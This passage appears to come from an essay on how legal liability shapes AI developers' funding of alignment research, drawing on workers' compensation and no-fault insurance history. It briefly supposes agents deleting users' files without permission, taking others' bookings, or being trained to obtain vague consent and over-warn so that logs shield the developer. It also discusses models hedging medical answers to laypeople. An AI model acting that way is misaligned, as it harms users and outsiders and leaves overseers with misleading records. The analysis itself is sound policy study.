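Safety research also competes with product development for staff and computing power. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) mentions that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, never provided them, and later disbanded the team. The paper models a firm that divides fixed resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. In a simple version, a firm that puts 20% into investigation has a 20% chance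 of learning about the harm, and its chance of a successful product falls from 100% to 80%.

Figueroa and colleagues find that when several firms race for one market, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because diverting resources to investigation weakens its position in the race. Total investigation can still be higher, since any of the firms may discover the harm. A higher total is more likely when luck plays a large part in deciding who wins, because a firm then loses less by investigating.

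### Whether the deployers' liability reaches the developer

If the law makes deployers liable, the developer bears only the cost that reaches it through contracts and lost sales. De Chiara and colleagues describe a 2005 result by the economists Hay and Spier, who asked when manufacturers should pay for harm that users do to others. Liability on users alone works perfectly if users can pay for the harm and can see how much the manufacturer invested in safety. If users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer liable for the shortfall may help. Deployers usually cannot see how much an AI developer has invested in safety, so the developer has to bear some of the liability.

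A contract can create that liability. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sued them over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to invest more in avoiding the problem, since the developer will pay for it.

Standard contract terms mostly shift liability away from developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, states in a model bill that leading developers routinely disclaim liability and shift it to deployers with limited ability to test the model. The institute has reason to stress this because it advocates developer liability, but OpenAI's cap on what it owes business customers fits the description. In the earlier example of a $1 million loss, that cap makes the developer liable for at most 2% of the loss, which is too little to pay for even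 the first round of research with 10,000 deployments.

Deployers could ask for better terms, but one deployer's contract barely affects the developer's decision. If one of 1,000 deployers negotiates full reimbursement, s rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Around 400 would have to do the same before the developer had a reason to invest.

Some evidence suggests that liability on users can still affect the firms that supply them. Galasso and Luo studied American states that capped the damages doctors might owe for pain and other non-financial harm. Between 1985 and 2005, a cap was associated with a 15% fall in patents for medical devices, even though the caps protected doctors, not device makers. The fall was largest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. Doctors apparently had less demand for devices that reduced their risk, such as monitoring equipment, when they had less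 to fear from lawsuits.

This is the best evidence that a liable deployer can pay for a supplier's research, with two reservations. The caps did not seem to affect the highest-quality patents, so the 15% figure may overstate the importance of the lost inventions. Also, a surgeon can probably judge whether a monitor gives useful warnings more easily than a deployer can judge whether a model will respect limits in a situation nobody has tested.

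Even when users can see what they are buying, raising liability may not have a steady effect. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, consider a diagnostic AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients, for whom accuracy costs more to improve. A doctor who knows the accuracy for each group is liable after following a wrong recommendation for a patient in the disadvantaged group. As liability rises from a low level, the doctor at first uses the AI less for those patients. At higher levels, the developer shifts investment towards that group or makes the model equally accurate for everyone, and the doctor's use recovers.

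Luan and colleagues model liability for discrimination, not ordinary malpractice, so the result may not carry over to every kind of harm. But it suggests that moderate liability on deployers could discourage useful deployments before it is large enough to change the AI model.

### Research that negligence overlooks

Suppose every developer already runs the usual safety tests, and the $2 million would go into a technique nobody has tried. Someone who sues for negligence has to show what a careful developer would have done, and cannot point to a technique that does not exist yet. The developer owes nothing whether or not it does the research, so the research saves it no money. Under strict liability, it would owe $10 million a year without the technique and $5 million with it.

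In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask only whether a company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil thinks they would also avoid asking whether it was reasonable to build a model with certain general features, given how little anyone knew about aligning it.

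Once a technique is published and well known, a court can find a developer negligent for not using it, which pushes rivals to adopt it. Negligence liability therefore spreads existing techniques quite well but does little to fund new ones. It may even discourage invention, because a developer that proves a costly technique works helps create a standard it will have to meet itself.

Some versions of strict liability have their own flaw, which is that they can penalize a developer for making its agent safer. Geistfeld (2026) calls this the perfection tax in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. Suppose a developer without a guardrail would owe nothing, because nobody could prove it was careless. It then spends $2 million on a guardrail that prevents half of $10 million in harm. If the law treats every failure of the guardrail as a malfunction, because the guardrail departed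 from what the developer intended, the developer becomes strictly liable for the remaining $5 million, so making the agent safer costs it $7 million in total.

Geistfeld would instead ask whether the system was more dangerous than consumers expected. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a guardrail to stop everything, so a failure is not automatically a malfunction. This works for people who buy the product, but the person at the top of a gym's waiting list never received a warning. For outsiders, a simpler way to remove the tax on guardrails is to make the developer liable for the harm whether or not it adds one, so that adding one can only reduce what the developer owes.

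### Buying the appearance of safety

A developer that halves its chance of losing in court saves as much as one that halves the harm. In the running example, either is worth $5 million a year to a fully liable developer. If better lawyers or more favorable records cost less than $2 million, they are the better investment for the developer, even though they prevent no harm.

*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies this problem for an AI system that acts as a doctor. Courts, insurers and regulators can assign responsibility only from the medical record, which includes the system's inputs, logs, warnings and prescriptions. When a patient gets worse, the cause may be that the AI made a mistake, that the patient didn't take the medicine, or the disease itself. If the record is enough to tell these causes apart, strong liability for the AI's errors gives everyone the right incentives.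 If it isn't, damages that deter the AI's errors also insure patients against the results of ignoring its advice, and the ideal outcome may be impossible to achieve.

The developer can influence how good that record is. Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design", in which a developer designs both the medical advice and the evidence that courts will later use. Similarly, a developer could train an agent to seek approval for a vaguely worded plan, so that the log contains the user's consent, or to issue so many warnings that one of them covers whatever goes wrong.

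Chan concludes that the best liability rule depends on what the record shows. It may be strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour that protects developers who meet set conditions, or no liability at all. Strict liability reduces the value of evidence about carelessness, since developers are liable whether or not they were careless, but they still have a reason to obscure whether their agent caused the loss. Galasso and Luo think manufacturers may sometimes want good records, because clear evidence helps both sides settle quickly, and that lawmakers may have to require them where manufacturers don't.

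Liability can also make a model less helpful without making it safer. Gringras, in *Defensive AI* (2026), reports that most leading models hedge when a layperson describes symptoms, but give the full clinical picture when a physician describes the same ones. Gringras sees this caution as a response to fear of liability for bad advice, and argues that it creates a second kind of liability, for recognising a life-threatening condition and not telling the user. Companies also have other reasons for caution, including their reputation. But a liability rule that counts only the harm an AI system causes, and not the harm it fails to prevent, will reward companies for refusals as much as for better judgement.

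A developer may prefer not to know about a danger. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a regulator can fine a firm only with proof of harm. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose dangers are unknown, so a firm that discovered and revealed a danger would only be fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products it does not understand. Proof of harm could avert the ban, but fines would then take all the profit. In either case, the firm has no reason to investigate.

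The model covers products that firms cannot easily change after discovering the harm, such as asbestos. A developer can often retrain an AI system, so it has more to gain from finding a flaw. Strict liability also differs from these fines because the victims' losses, not the developer's own findings, trigger payment. Figueroa and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Shavell that strict liability does motivate firms to learn about risks. Negligence gives developers less reason to look for dangers, because an internal test that reveals one can become evidence that the developer knew and did too little.

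### Whether liability discourages innovation

The most common objection to liability is that it reduces research altogether. Galasso and Luo use a small model to show why the effect depends on the research. A firm has an old technology and can try to develop a new one. Let b be the expected profit from a technology, r the chance that it injures someone, and H the liability cost of an injury. If research that succeeds with probability x costs x²/2, the firm chooses

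x = (b_new − b_old) + (r_old − r_new)·H.

Suppose the new technology adds 0.1 to profit and cuts the chance of injury from 0.3 to 0.1. When H is 0.5, the firm chooses a 20% chance that its research succeeds, and if H doubles, it chooses 30%. If the new technology instead raises the chance of injury to 0.4, doubling H cuts the chance of success from 5% to zero. Greater liability therefore moves research from dangerous technologies to safer ones.

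The first term of the formula also matters for AI. If a new model is far more profitable than the old one, a moderate increase in liability won't stop the developer from building it. The increase will most affect products that are only slightly better than what they replace.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, examined large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At the sample average, liability costs increased the firms' R&D intensity by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production processes, which fits the idea that firms were redesigning products to be safer. At very high liability costs, the effect became negative. The study measured all research, not just safety research, and other differences between industries could explain part of the link. The results are still evidence against the claim that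 liability always discourages innovation.

The medical implant industry shows how the negative effect can arise. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million, and it had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. Many suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell substantially over the next five years compared with patents for other medical technologies, even after excluding the kinds of implant involved in the lawsuits. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

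Like DuPont, a developer of a general-purpose model supplies something that other firms put to uses it did not choose, and it might respond to liability by refusing to serve hospitals or power companies. But DuPont's material was a minor ingredient in the implants, and DuPont had no part in designing them. The model determines most of an agent's decisions, and the developer earns a good deal from selling it. The comparison fits better for a developer that gives its model away and so has no revenue from it to cover a lawsuit.

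The policy writer Dean Ball attacks liability much more broadly in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025). American judges and scholars expanded product liability in the mid-twentieth century, hoping for a "race to the top" on safety. Ball argues that the result was more lawsuits against rich companies and fewer useful products. Many vaccine makers closed or left the American market. Medical malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and doctors ordered unnecessary tests to protect themselves. Towns that could not get insurance removed diving boards and cancelled recreation programmes. Ball thinks today's supporters of AI liability are repeating the same arguments.

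Ball's point about whom people sue matters for alignment because liability gives developers a financial reason to fund research only to the extent that the research reduces what they owe. If juries awarded damages according to a company's wealth, whatever its product had done, a safer model would save the company nothing. Liability would then work as a tax on AI, imposing all the costs Ball describes without giving developers an incentive to fund alignment research.

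The argument goes too far as a verdict on liability in general. Ball concedes that the evidence on lives saved is mixed, and suggests without much support that liability contributed to a wide range of American economic problems since 1971. Viscusi and Moore's results conflict with the claim that ordinary levels of liability stifle research. The cases of withdrawal are more persuasive. Vaccines protect people other than the buyer, and DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, so neither the vaccine makers nor DuPont could easily recover the cost of lawsuits from the people who benefited. Lawmakers should worry most about AI products whose makers would face the same problem, such as a free model that finds security flaws in public software.

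### Customers can leave, but outsiders cannot

Developers have some reason to do alignment research even without liability. Weil observes that users whom an AI system harms can move to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using such systems. Third parties harmed by the system don't have this leverage over its developer.

Suppose half the harm from agents fell on deployers, and each dollar of that harm cost the developer 50 cents in lost sales. The developer would then bear a quarter of the total harm even without liability. With 10,000 deployments, that share would give the developer enough reason to fund three rounds of research, if the research protects deployers and outsiders equally. Training an agent not to delete files without permission probably does, since most of the files it might delete belong to its user.

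Other research protects only outsiders, and may even make a product less attractive to customers. Some users would prefer an agent that gets them to the top of a waiting list to one that respects the queue, so a developer that trains its model to leave other people's bookings alone may lose those users to a rival. Liability to outsiders does the most good here, because the research has no other source of funding.

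This distinction also creates the main difficulty with Ball's preferred solution. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* proposes that AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use of an agent. The developer might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. Developers who take part would, in return, be immune from tort claims. A reader replied that the hard question in AI liability concerns a careless developer and an injured stranger who have no contract with each other.

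Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties and that lawmakers could constrain the terms. But a developer and a florist negotiating compensation for a stranger would both save money by agreeing on a low figure. The legislature would therefore have to set the amount, which would in effect create a liability rule. The proposal is more attractive for losses that fall on the florist, provided the florist can find out how safe the model is. This is why Ball would require developers to publish information on training, reliability and testing.

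### Why liability fails for extreme risks

Raising liability cannot make a developer pay for harm far beyond its assets. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) consider products such as self-driving vehicles, where errors by either the AI or its human user can harm third parties, and where the AI also brings a small risk of a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Their main suggestion is to charge developers more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents. This can discourage firms from leaving too much to the AI, and can benefit society even if it reduces research.

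Whether liability also leads developers to do the right research depends on which harms the research prevents. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $10 million of ordinary harm a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million. Research that costs $20 million and halves both risks would prevent $55 million of expected harm but save the developer only $5.5 million. If courts awarded five times the actual harm in ordinary cases, the research would save the developer $25.5 million, more than its cost, so the developer would do it.

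If the $20 million would halve only the risk of disaster, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer just $500,000, whatever courts award for ordinary accidents. Higher awards might even draw researchers away from preventing the disaster to preventing the accidents that cost the company money. Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right levels of both autonomy and research when research reduces AI's risks in general. But when research targets only the extreme risk, no liability rule in their model is fully efficient, and regulation that limits the risk can do better.

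At a 2024 seminar, Hua added that the best levels of liability for the AI and for its human user differ even when they cause identical losses. A court that charged each for the harm it did would therefore get the incentives wrong. The levels probably differ because damages for an AI's ordinary accidents have to influence autonomy and research as well as care.

Ball disagrees with most advocates of AI liability but accepts the point about disasters. He thinks their costs are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them, and that liability alone is only a weak incentive to prevent them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks properly. Such an examiner could require the $20 million of research even though it saves the developer almost nothing.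 The examiner would need to know which research was worth requiring, and most of the people best able to judge this would work for the developers.

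## What workplace injury law did to accident rates

In economic models, firms take more care if they have to pay for accidents. Workplace injuries provide more than a century of evidence on whether real firms do. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Economists have since compared accident rates before and after the change, across industries, and between large and small firms.

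### The employer's three defences

Before workers' compensation laws, an injured worker had to prove that the employor had been negligent, for example by providing unsafe equipment or failing to warn of a danger. Even a negligent employer could escape liability with any of three defences. Fishback and Kantor (2000) give examples of each in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*. Under assumption of risk, a steeplejack who fell would probably recover nothing, because he had accepted the dangers of his trade. Under the fellow-servant rule, a miner would probably recover nothing if the roof fell because another miner had propped it badly. Contributory negligence defeated the claim of a motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall.

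The leading American case contained an early version of the cheapest-cost-avoider argument. In 1842 an engine driver named Farwell sued a Massachusetts railway after a switchman left a switch across the tracks and derailed his train. Witt (1998), in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, says Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled against Farwell partly because he thought workers were better placed than their employer to reduce the risk of accidents. Witt adds that Shaw showed little interest in whether this varied between workplaces. The reasoning fits Farwell's accident badly, since a driver can do little about a switch further down the line.

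Most injured workers never went to court. A lawsuit could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the same employer and were afraid to testify. Fishback and Kantor average surveys from the early 1900s and find that about 43% of the families of men killed at work received nothing from the employer. The average payment, including those families, was little more than half a year's earnings. Employers disliked the system too, because they feared an occasional large award and because much of what they spent on liability insurance never reached an injured worker.

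### What workers gained and gave up

Workers' compensation paid injured workers and the families of those killed, regardless of fault. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, which many states copied, a woman with two children whose husband was killed at work received 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) values this at about two and a half years' earnings for a man on the average wage. Workers who survived an accident received at most two-thirds of their lost wages, after waiting between three days and two weeks.

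In return, workers gave up the right to sue their employer, and with it any chance of full damages. This exchange is sometimes called the grand bargain. Spieler (2016), in *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain*, describes the result as a strict liability system that pays limited benefits and protects employers from further claims.

Employers paid the benefits directly or through insurance. In Wisconsin, wage and medical payments to injured workers rose from about 25 cents per $100 of payroll in 1906 to 82 cents in 1913. But employers recovered much of the cost by paying lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years and found that coal miners' hourly earnings fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, enough to cover the employer's full cost of insuring them. Lumber workers' earnings fell by about 1 cent, while wages in the unionised building trades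 did not fall at all. As Coase would have predicted, employers and workers who already had a contract adjusted the wage when the law moved the loss. Employers could still save money by preventing accidents, to the extent that their insurance premiums reflected their own accident records.

Workers who paid for their own compensation in this way may still have been better off, because they could not have bought the same protection themselves. Only 10% of working-class households in a 1917–19 survey had accident insurance. The insurer Aetna limited the death benefit for some coal miners to $250, while a physician could buy $10,000 of cover. Families who could not insure against accidents had to save for them instead. Fishback and Kantor estimate that a worker who moved from Virginia, which still used negligence law, to Maryland, which had workers' compensation, could reduce their savings by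 $13 to $18, or about a fifth of an average household's savings. This is good evidence for the spreading argument, since employers could arrange insurance that their workers could not.

### Deaths in factories and coal mines

The new laws changed how many injuries people reported, so injury counts do not show whether work became safer. According to the *Appendixes* to Fishback and Kantor's book (2000), reports of serious nonfatal accidents in Ohio rose from 795 in 1910 to 7,344 in 1912, while reported deaths rose only from 163 to 195. Ohio had tightened its reporting rules in 1910, but workers also had far more reason to report an injury once it entitled them to money. Deaths are harder to hide or invent, so the main studies of the switch to the new laws use them instead.

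In 1976 the economist Chelius published a study of 26 states from 1900 to 1940. Fishback and Kantor explain that he counted deaths from machinery accidents, excluding motor vehicles, and divided them by each state's labour force. About 87% of these deaths happened in workplaces. After allowing for safety regulations and national trends, Chelius found that the death rate fell when states adopted workers' compensation, and also when they only limited employers' defences.

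The finding is fragile. When Buffum reanalysed the same deaths in 1992 with more control variables, such as the share of workers in mining and in large firms, the fall was smaller in some versions and could have been due to chance. The size of the labour force is also a crude measure of how many people were exposed to dangerous machines, because working hours and machine use changed at different rates in different states.

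Deaths rose in coal mining. Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for mining regulations, the price of coal, the use of cutting machines, strikes and days the mines were open. The fatal accident rate was 28% higher under workers' compensation and 20% higher under laws that limited the employer's defences. A 20% increase meant about one more death a year for every 965 miners. The first version of the study, from 1987, found an increase of 20–23% under workers' compensation in states that ran their own insurance fund and no clear effect elsewhere. Buffum built a separate sample and found an increase of 19%.

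The mining data are better than Chelius's, because federal agencies recorded how many men worked in the mines and for how long. The evidence that workers' compensation increased deaths in coal mines is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced them in factories.

Fishback and Kantor suggest that miners were often the cheapest avoiders of their own accidents. Miners worked in separate underground rooms and earned their pay by the ton, so a miner who stopped to set new roof props lost earnings. Under negligence law, a miner who skipped the props and was hurt would probably have received nothing, because he had been careless. Workers' compensation guaranteed him a payment even then, so he had less reason to stop and set them.

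Mine owners could not easily make up for this, because a mine foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty men, while a factory foreman could see sixty in two hours. Paying for the extra accidents cost mine owners less than hiring enough supervisors to prevent them. Factory owners, by contrast, could prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by putting guards around blades and gears.

Compensation could have led to more deaths even if no miner would risk his life for a benefit paid to his survivors, because only one mining accident in 50 to 100 was fatal. A miner who skipped a roof prop was mostly risking an injury for which he would now receive money. Fishback and Kantor cannot rule out that better reporting of deaths explains part of the increase.

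Butler and Worrall (2008), in *Wage and Injury Response to Shifts in Workplace Liability*, tested a similar idea on New Jersey's railways between 1900 and 1916, as a federal law and then workers' compensation moved liability to the companies. Accident rates fell for three groups who worked outdoors and rose for craft workers in indoor repair shops. They explain the difference by arguing that the shop workers, unlike the outdoor workers, could easily prevent accidents themselves.

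Comparing workers within one industry avoids many of the differences between a factory and a mine. But the railway result exposes a weakness in the theory. Workers who used machinery indoors could supposedly prevent accidents only at high cost in factories, but at low cost in railway shops. Unless we separately measure what prevention costs each side, the theory can explain either a rise or a fall in accidents after the fact. It is more convincing for coal, where piece rates and the distance between miners give independent reasons to think that supervision was expensive.

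Fishback and Kantor argue that the increase in deaths did not leave miners worse off, because they had chosen to trade some safety for higher earnings. This argument assumes that miners judged the danger well. It also doesn't apply to outsiders, who earn nothing from somebody else's carelessness.

Aldrich (2001), in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States*, gives the new laws more credit. After Congress limited the employer's defences in 1908, the cost of a death to a railway rose from perhaps $200 to about $2,000. Large firms set up safety departments and began to put guards on their machines, and in 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they knew. Machinery makers developed safer designs. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 44 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 12 in 1937–39.

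Other changes contributed to this decline, including electric lighting and lower staff turnover. Measures other than liability also reduced deaths. Between 1889 and 1901, before railways faced the higher costs, deaths from coupling railway cars fell from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand American trainmen. In those years the railways were adopting automatic couplers, which also raised productivity and which Congress required from 1893.

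### Would more workers die without it?

Later economists studied whether more generous benefits made work safer. In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) combined a 1982 survey of American households with new government data on deaths at work. They concluded that the extra care employers took because of higher premiums outweighed the carelessness that higher benefits encouraged in workers. Their estimates imply that fatality rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

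That figure comes from comparing workers at one point in time. States with generous benefits may also have stronger unions, stricter inspectors or better hospitals, and any of these could reduce deaths. The estimate also extrapolates from differences between existing benefits to having no scheme at all. If a state abolished workers' compensation, workers would presumably regain the right to sue, so employers would keep some of their incentive to prevent deaths. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Hunt and Dillender's review *Workers' Compensation* (2017) cites a second study, by John Ruser (1993), that also found death rates fell as benefits rose.

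Kniesner and Leeth report in *Improving Workplace Safety* (1991) that a 10% increase in benefits typically raised reported injuries by about 4% and reduced deaths by about 4%. They think workers were mostly reporting more injuries, not suffering more. Hunt and Dillender describe supporting research from the United States and Quebec, in which higher benefits increased claims for hard-to-verify injuries relative to easily verified ones. They also note that more recent studies find that benefits have little effect on injury rates or claims.

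### Fewer injuries or fewer claims

Under experience rating, American insurers give more weight to a large firm's own record than to a small firm's. In Kniesner and Leeth's example, a machine-tool maker in Georgia with 25 employees would save only $350 in premiums over three years by avoiding an $890 claim. A manufacturer with 500 employees would save over $1,500, more than the cost of the claim.

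Ruser used this difference to separate workers' responses from employers'. Higher benefits give all workers more reason to claim, but only experience-rated firms have much reason to keep claims down. If firms respond, an increase in benefits should therefore raise injury rates less in large firms. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* (Ruser, 1985) tested this prediction on 25 manufacturing industries, and the results supported it. Ruser's 1991 study followed individual establishments over time. A 10% increase in benefits raised reported injuries by 3.8–7.7% in establishments with fewer than 100 employees, but by only 1.8% in those with more than 500.

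The large establishments might have prevented more injuries or discouraged more claims, and we cannot tell which from these comparisons. Fatality rates are more reliable evidence because a firm can contest a claim for a bad back far more easily than it can conceal a death. The best evidence of prevention comes from Ontario, where fatality rates in construction and forestry fell after the province introduced experience rating.

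Other Canadian evidence suggests that firms also managed their claims. Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason (2006), in *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, found that after British Columbia introduced experience rating, short-term disability claims fell but long-term claims rose. The scheme pays most of the cost of a long-term claim after the period that counts towards the firm's premium, so a firm could save money by letting a serious injury become a long-term case.

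*Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examined 21,558 Ontario firms between 1998 and 2007, a period in which the province strengthened experience rating. Reported injuries fell, especially those that are easy to dispute. Tompa and colleagues took this as a sign that firms were cutting costs by contesting claims rather than by making work safer. Employers surveyed in Ontario and Quebec said they had both spent more on safety and challenged more claims.

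In a study of Texas firms that took on large insurance deductibles, large claims for lost wages fell immediately, while other claims fell only after a delay. The researchers interpreted this difference as a sign that a firm can start managing claims at once but needs time to make a workplace safer.

Hunt and Dillender conclude that experience rating appears to improve safety but also gives firms a reason to discourage claims and press injured people to return to work too early. Many injuries never enter the figures. In a survey of injured workers in Michigan, most of those with work-related injuries had not filed for compensation. Rule changes can also make work look safer than it is. In the 1990s, some states began to require objective medical evidence for claims, and one study attributes 7–9% of the decline in reported injuries between 1991 and 1997 to this change.

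Experience rating does little to prevent diseases that take years to appear, because by then the worker may have retired or changed employers. The American Prospect's *How America Let Its Workers' Compensation System Fail* (2026) describes workers who cut and polish engineered stone for kitchen countertops. The work produces fine silica dust, and a large proportion of these workers develop silicosis, a deadly but entirely preventable lung disease. The article argues that workers' compensation now does little to prevent injury or illness. That seems right for silicosis but too sweeping for injuries, given the evidence on deaths.

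### Employers who opt out in Texas

Texas has always allowed employers to opt out of workers' compensation. Employers that opt out can be sued for negligence, and most large ones offer a private injury plan instead. A 1996 study that Hunt and Dillender summarise found similar worker death rates at employers inside and outside the state system. Those outside recorded slightly more nonfatal injuries, probably because their private plans paid from the first day off work, which encouraged workers to report minor injuries.

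*Rejecting the Grand Bargain* (Morantz, 2016) examined 15 large companies that left the system between 1998 and 2010. Stanford News (2016) reports that their costs fell by about 44%. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Happens When Big Firms Opt Out?*, claims for severe traumatic injuries fell by half. Such injuries are hard to hide for long, so part of this fall may reflect safer workplaces. But the companies that chose to leave may have been the ones that expected to do well outside the system.

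Workers may also have been afraid to claim. UT News' *Texas Must Stop Eroding Workers' Compensation Laws* (2016) notes that Texas law offers no remedy to workers fired for bringing a claim if their employer is outside the system. It also argues that these employers have much less incentive to make work safe, because they do not pay for the consequences of unsafe work. The similar death rates in the 1996 study give little reason to think that opting out makes work much safer or much more dangerous, though employers that opt out may differ from the rest in other ways.

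*Economic Analysis of Workplace Injuries*, a 2005 Princeton dissertation, compared workers' compensation benefits in Texas with what injured workers would receive by suing. Average payments were substantially higher in the courts, but only workers with an unusually high tolerance for risk would prefer to sue. Judging a liability rule by the average payment alone would leave out the value workers place on a reliable payment.

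### How AI agents differ from factories and mines

In most industries the employer was both the cheapest cost avoider and the best risk spreader. It owned the machines, set the pace of work and could insure all its workers under one policy. With AI agents, two firms share these abilities. The deployer resembles the employer because it decides what the agent works on and what the agent can access, while the developer resembles the maker of the machinery. Aldrich's account of machinery makers suggests that if deployers had to pay for accidents, developers might build safer models to win their business. But a deployer cannot judge how well a model is aligned as easily as a factory owner can see whether a saw has a guard.

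The evidence from coal mines supports leaving part of the loss on deployers, especially those whose conduct the developer cannot observe. If the developer paid for everything, a deployer would be in much the same position as the miner, working out of sight and gaining from speed while somebody else paid for accidents. An employee who approves an agent's actions without reading them saves time, just as a miner did by skipping a roof prop. The deployer might be less careful than the miner, who was risking his own body. A developer that runs the agent on its own servers can see more than a mine foreman could, including which accounts the agent used and what it did there, but it may see nothing if the deployer has downloaded the model.

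Compensating outsiders is less likely to make them careless because most of them, unlike miners, can't take precautions anyway. Operators of online services are an exception.

Employers also knew who their workers were, and an injured worker knew whom to claim from. A state could set benefits as a share of the worker's wage, and employers could recover part of the cost by paying lower wages. A scheme for outsiders, such as Logue's proposed statute for physical injuries, would have no wage to use for either purpose, so firms would have to recover the cost from their customers or bear it themselves. This is an advantage if the aim is to make the price of an agent reflect the harm it does.

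Outsiders are badly placed to report harm because they have no relationship with the AI company. They may never learn that an agent caused their loss, and the developer or deployer may hold the only records that could show it. Employers discouraged claims even from workers who knew where and when they had been hurt. An AI company can't fire an outsider for claiming, but the outsider may not claim anyway. A fall in claims against AI companies would therefore be weak evidence that agents had become safer. Workplace safety researchers could use deaths as a check because they are hard to conceal. Deleted files and cancelled bookings don't provide that check, so someone independent would have to count the incidents.

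Injuries at work were also common enough for insurers to learn from them. Fishback and Kantor's figures imply that early twentieth-century factories had about 132 accidents serious enough for compensation per thousand workers each year. The table compares this with the running example, in which each deployment has a 1% chance of causing harm each year.

| Who bears the loss | Expected claims per year |
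|---|---|
| Factory with 25 workers | 3.3 |
| Factory with 500 workers | 66 |
| One deployer | 0.01 |
| Developer with 1,000 deployments | 10 |

The small factory would expect more claims in one year than a deployer would in 300 years, yet insurers give small firms' records only limited weight. The developer would have about as many claims as a factory with 76 workers, so experience rating could work for its ordinary losses.

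Real agents may cause many small harms for each loss of $1 million, which would give insurers more data. In coal mines, the frequency of small accidents helped predict large ones because the same missing prop could cause a bruise or a death. If an agent that ignores small restrictions is also more likely to ignore important ones, insurers could use its minor incidents to estimate the risk of a large loss. This would not help with flaws that cause no minor incidents.

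Some harm may also appear late, as silicosis does. A flaw could stay hidden until the developer has replaced the model, or until the period used to set its premium has ended. Premiums based on claims would then rise too late to prevent the harm. Inspectors can measure the dust that countertop workers breathe long before anybody falls ill. Experience rating would be less important for AI agents if inspectors could measure a model's hidden flaws equally well.

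## What fault, no-fault and compulsory insurance did to road deaths

Workers' compensation made employers pay for many injuries that had previously cost them nothing. In the 1970s, several American states and Quebec did the opposite for car accidents, freeing careless drivers from paying for some or all of the injuries they caused. If liability makes drivers more careful, these laws should have increased road deaths. Economists have disagreed for more than forty years about whether they did.

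### The victim's own insurer pays

Under a fault system, a driver who negligently injures someone owes damages, which the driver's liability insurer usually pays. Under no-fault insurance, injured people claim on their own policy regardless of who caused the accident, and lose some or all of their right to sue. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, trace the idea to the 1920s. Saskatchewan adopted it in 1946 and Massachusetts in 1971, and by 1975, 16 American states had adopted it.

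No-fault reformers wanted compensation to be sure and quick, even if the careless driver paid nothing. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, no-fault comes much closer than lawsuits to covering all of a victim's medical bills and lost wages, though it limits payments for pain and suffering after minor accidents. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, cites a simulation in which no-fault paid victims two months sooner on average. Reformers also hoped to save money by keeping cases out of court, but a RAND study reported in Insurance Journal (2010) found that no-fault raised costs because medical claims increased sharply.

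American no-fault is partial. Victims can still sue if their medical bills exceed a set sum, or if the injury is of a kind listed in the statute, such as permanent disfigurement. Some states set the sum at only a few hundred dollars, but even low thresholds keep many people out of court. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimated that modest thresholds halved the number of successful claimants and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths. Quebec's system, which began in 1978, bars all lawsuits over injuries, however serious, although fault still decides who pays for damage to cars.

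In a partial no-fault system, the family of someone who dies in a crash can normally still sue, so states with these systems left drivers liable for most fatal accidents. No-fault could therefore increase deaths only by making people drive less carefully in general, because the same lapse can dent a bumper or kill a pedestrian.

### Whether more Americans died

Elisabeth Landes concluded in 1982 that no-fault had increased road deaths in American states. Ghazal puts her estimates at between 2% and 14%. Four years later, Zador and Lund ran her regressions again with more years of data, and the increase disappeared. (Cohen and Dehejia describe the new result as the opposite of Landes's, and Ghazal describes it as no effect.)

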